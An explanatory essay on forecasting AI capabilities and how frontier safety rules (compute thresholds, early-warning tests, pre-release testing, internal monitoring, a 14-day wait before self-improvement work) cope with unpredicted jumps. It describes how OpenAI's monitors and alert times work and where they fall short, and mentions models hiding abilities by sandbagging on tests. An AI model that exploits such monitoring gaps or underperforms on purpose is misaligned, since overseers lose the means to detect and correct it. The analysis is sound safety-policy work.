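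Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, Greenblatt noted that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an 8-hour horizon by then, but that there had been no very large jumps in progress. AI 2027 was a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

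By November, the same group had shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later, which they called "very unexpected". So although the scenario was too fast on the measured quantities as a group, it underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research, which its creators consider especially dangerous.

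Accurate benchmark forecasts may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

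In METR's November tests, models also did poorly at tasks that require judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### A steady trend with surprises in it

Mythos Preview seems to have been close to the general trend overall but well ahead in hacking. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that place it on trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks. On Anthropic's own index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Both results rest on Anthropic's data. The outside estimates compare the model with all companies' models, while Anthropic's chart compares it only with the company's earlier models, which had been behind, so some of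 the apparent jump may have been Anthropic catching up.

Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but still crossed a threshold in hacking. The 20-step attack shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's failure rate per step halves every six months, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%. This progress is steady, but the chance of completing the attack rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 60% in a year and a half. If a forecaster expects 12% and the next model is seven months ahead of trend, it will complete the attack about 40% of the time.

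A correct forecast of the overall trend also doesn't identify which tasks a model can do. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who had predicted its horizon exactly would still have had to test it to learn whether it could carry out a particular kind of attack every time.

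## How do safety rules deal with capabilities that nobody predicted?

Safety rules can work even when nobody can predict a model's abilities. They can be based on something a developer knows before training, such as the amount of compute, or require tests before anyone uses the finished model. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for such rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning.

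### The argument from unpredictability

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to regulate "frontier" models, meaning highly capable, general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. Their examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They included models that *could* have such abilities so that the rules would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model did.

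A developer might miss a dangerous ability for at least three reasons. A specific ability can improve suddenly even while the loss falls smoothly. A model with broad uses may be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all. People also keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to a search engine.

Missing a dangerous ability before release is a serious problem because copies of a model can spread. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted its parameters on several websites. If someone had then discovered a dangerous ability, Meta could not have taken those copies back. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought that regulating particular uses of AI, such as law enforcement, wasn't enough. They wanted developers to assess each model's risks before release,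 let outside experts examine it, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

### What depends on the jumps being real

Only the claim about sudden improvement depends on abilities really jumping, and some of the examples given for it are weak. Anderljung and colleagues mention unscrambling words, but GPT-3 models had generally improved smoothly at that task. They also mention answering questions in Persian, but Wu and Lo later found that scores on a set of Persian questions rose smoothly under a continuous metric.

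The case for testing models before release doesn't depend on abilities appearing in sudden jumps. If an ability rises gradually but nobody knows how fast, a developer who skips the tests may still release a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues also point out that models had exceeded forecasters' predictions on MMLU, which is evidence of poor forecasting whether or not the scores jumped. The shortage of tests and the later improvements to finished models would also be problems if abilities always rose gradually.

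Real jumps in ability matter more for deciding when to take precautions. If abilities rise gradually, developers can see some warning signs in a weaker model and build safeguards before training a stronger one. But if a dangerous ability can appear in one model with no trace in the model before it, the safeguards have to be ready before the next training run starts. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations of models. Smaller increases in compute help when an ability rises steeply, but not when it appears all at once.

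### Compute thresholds

A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before starting it. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below that threshold.

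The largest PaLM model used about a quarter of that compute. Anderljung and colleagues mention a higher figure, 10^26, which they thought was perhaps more than any model had used by 2023. They proposed a compute threshold only as an initial way to pick out the models that need attention.

Every model above the threshold needs testing, whether its abilities improve gradually or appear suddenly. An ability that appears in a model below the threshold gets no extra attention unless the Commission steps in.

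The main objection is that compute is a poor proxy for ability. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that better data and new algorithms can produce leading performance with less compute. If the savings that Patel and Han measured from newer text (12-fold) and newer designs (3.7-fold) multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 10^25-operation model built with 2019 methods using about 2.3 × 10^23 operations, fewer than GPT-3 took. Their models were tiny, so the factor may be quite different at this scale, but models under a fixed compute threshold clearly become more capable each year. A limit on pretraining loss would correct for better data and designs, though it has problems of its own.

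Post-training weakens the proxy further. OpenAI's o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o, although their base models had almost the same loss. A regulator can also count the compute used in reinforcement learning, but a better prompt or a new tool can make a model more capable without using any training compute.

These objections are stronger against using compute to decide which models are dangerous than against using it to decide which ones to test. A compute threshold can lead to unnecessary tests of a harmless model, but the more serious error is leaving a dangerous model untested because it used too little compute.

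Even above the threshold, much depends on the developer's own methods. OpenAI (2026) explained in a May document how its practices align with the EU's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI, but the company's own framework remains the foundation of its approach.

### Alarms set below the danger level

A developer can test a model periodically and set a warning threshold below the level of ability that would make it dangerous. Google DeepMind (2024) built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum ability a model would need to play a role in causing a particular severe harm. It planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to know before a model reached one of these levels.

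The table shows how this works for an invented test on which 60% is the danger level and 40% sets off the alarm.

| Date of test | Score if ability rises gradually | Score if ability jumps |
|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 20% |
| July | 32% | 21% |
| January | 45% | 22% |
| July | 60% | 70% |

If the ability improves gradually, the developer is warned six months before the model becomes dangerous, but if it appears suddenly, the developer finds out only after the model has passed the danger level. The last test can still prevent a release, but the developer has had no time to prepare safeguards, and staff may already have been using the model.

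Anthropic once set numerical values for the margin and the interval between assessments. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first version, from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer, and the 2024 version called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute also counts gains in efficiency, so tripling both the compute and the efficiency of the methods counts as a ninefold increase.

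Suppose a test triggers an alarm when a model reaches the ability expected at one-sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. A model that falls just short of triggering the alarm can have at most four times as much effective compute at the next test. That is still only two-thirds of the dangerous amount, so the next test comes before the model is dangerous.

But to set the warning threshold correctly, the developer has to know what a model can do with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute, which requires the kind of forecast the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues, the best available for abilities still at chance, made predictions at most 4.3 times ahead in compute, and only on ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, writing that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough"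 to determine how large it should be.

Anthropic at first required a new assessment after three months of post-training improvements. It later extended this to six months because it found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods.

Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It has no test interval based on compute. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. These are deadlines for publishing, so the company may well test more often.

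A six-month interval also covers more progress than it used to. When time horizons doubled every 7 months, they grew 1.8-fold in six months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow 3.2-fold.

Google has kept its critical levels and added lower ones, called Tracked Capability Levels. The company also assesses some models against these lower levels under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Rijo (2026) says in *Google raises security to level 2+* that they are below the company's red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind (2025) also says that it applies safety measures before a model reaches a critical level.

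Lower levels give more warning when an ability rises gradually, and they don't require an exact estimate of how far the ability is from the danger level. But an ability could still jump past both levels between two tests. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

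### Dangers that are not on the list

Each of these alarms is for a danger that someone has already thought of. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds: making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, making new kinds, sabotage by AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend, and automated research. None of the four is specifically about hacking, the field in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead of trend. Anthropic restricted that model anyway, so a company can act on a danger outside its list, but it has to rely on its staff to notice the danger.

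In 2024, Anthropic tried to rely less on fixed tests because they might miss new risks. It began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. This handles unpredictability better than a pass mark on one benchmark, since the argument can draw on any available evidence. However, the argument can only cover abilities that someone has thought of.

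Finding a dangerous ability doesn't necessarily stop development either. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It reasons that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads in developing the most capable kind of model, though it says it would consider pausing in others.

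### Testing before release

Testers can detect an ability in the finished model whether it rose gradually or jumped, provided they look for it and the model shows it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company releases a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

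OpenAI's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level in hacking. The company determined on August 7, 2026, that the model might have reached it, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1 after more tests. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

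Testing before release worked in this case, since OpenAI learned of the ability before the public could use it. The rule about development worked less well because it applies only once someone knows that a model is at the Critical level. By then the model exists, and researchers may have been running it for weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools only after the August 7 finding.

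A model may also hide what it can do. The October 2026 safety report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately does worse on them. If a model did this successfully, its scores would stay low while its abilities grew, and testing it more often would not reveal the growth.

### Rules for models inside the company

Because a model can be dangerous before its developer has finished testing it, some newer rules apply to all advanced models by default. OpenAI now isolates programs that run code written by a model, so that breaking into one of them doesn't by itself give access to the internet. It also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its models, uses tools during reinforcement learning or tests.

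OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to other automated systems, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

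Detectors that look for bad behaviour can work even if nobody predicted the ability behind it, so they are the most direct way to deal with a jump in ability in the middle of training. But they can't reveal an ability the model hasn't used, and the model's containment has to withstand hacking skills that nobody has measured yet. An hour's delay may also be too long if a model does a lot of damage quickly.

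OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate measures for research, internal use and release, with alignment tests at the internal-use stage.

Anthropic has added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and says the company may lengthen the wait over time. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also wants legislation to include such speed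 limits.

A 14-day wait makes little difference at an ordinary pace of development. If a new generation takes four months, the wait slows progress by at most about 10%. If AI systems could build a successor in two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. When each model must be built using the previous one, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. So the rule limits a sudden acceleration even if nobody predicted when it would start.

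Staff can also use the 14 days to test a model before it works on its successors, but the wait alone doesn't show them what to look for. People can still use the model for other work during that time, although The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has separately pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the model could start helping to build its successor before outsiders learn of the problem.

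Anthropic has a threshold for the acceleration itself. The company would count research as automated if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubled and AI was plausibly a substantial cause. The second test depends on the pace the company observes or expects, so it doesn't require a forecast of any particular ability. But Anthropic writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR estimates the recent speed-up at Anthropic at about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether the company has crossed the threshold. METR's baseline may also differ from Anthropic's.

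### Abilities that arrive after the tests

Even a careful test can become outdated without any change to the model's parameters, as happened when researchers invented chain-of-thought prompting. Anderljung and colleagues list several other ways to improve a finished model, such as using a language model to search for better prompts or building the model into a larger program.

Testers can partly allow for this by trying hard to bring out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation. Anthropic's first policy set aside 1% of compute for it. In 2024 the company replaced that figure with a requirement to match the effort that an attacker would probably make. This standard is more sensible because a fixed share of compute has no particular connection to the resources attackers have. Testers still can't try techniques that nobody has invented.

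Some abilities may be discovered only through use. Amodei said that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of the things a model can do. Testing before release is still necessary, but not sufficient, which is a reason to release a model to small groups first. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat the risk assessment when they learn something significant about a released model.

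Anthropic's current rules require it to publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model is riskier, but not when someone discovers a new way to use an old model. The company might not cover that discovery until its next Risk Report, up to six months later, though it could tighten its safeguards in the meantime.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access, block certain requests or withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can add abilities by fine-tuning it, and the developer can't withdraw those copies. Tests before an open-weight release therefore have to cover abilities that others might add later, which are harder to predict than those the model already has.
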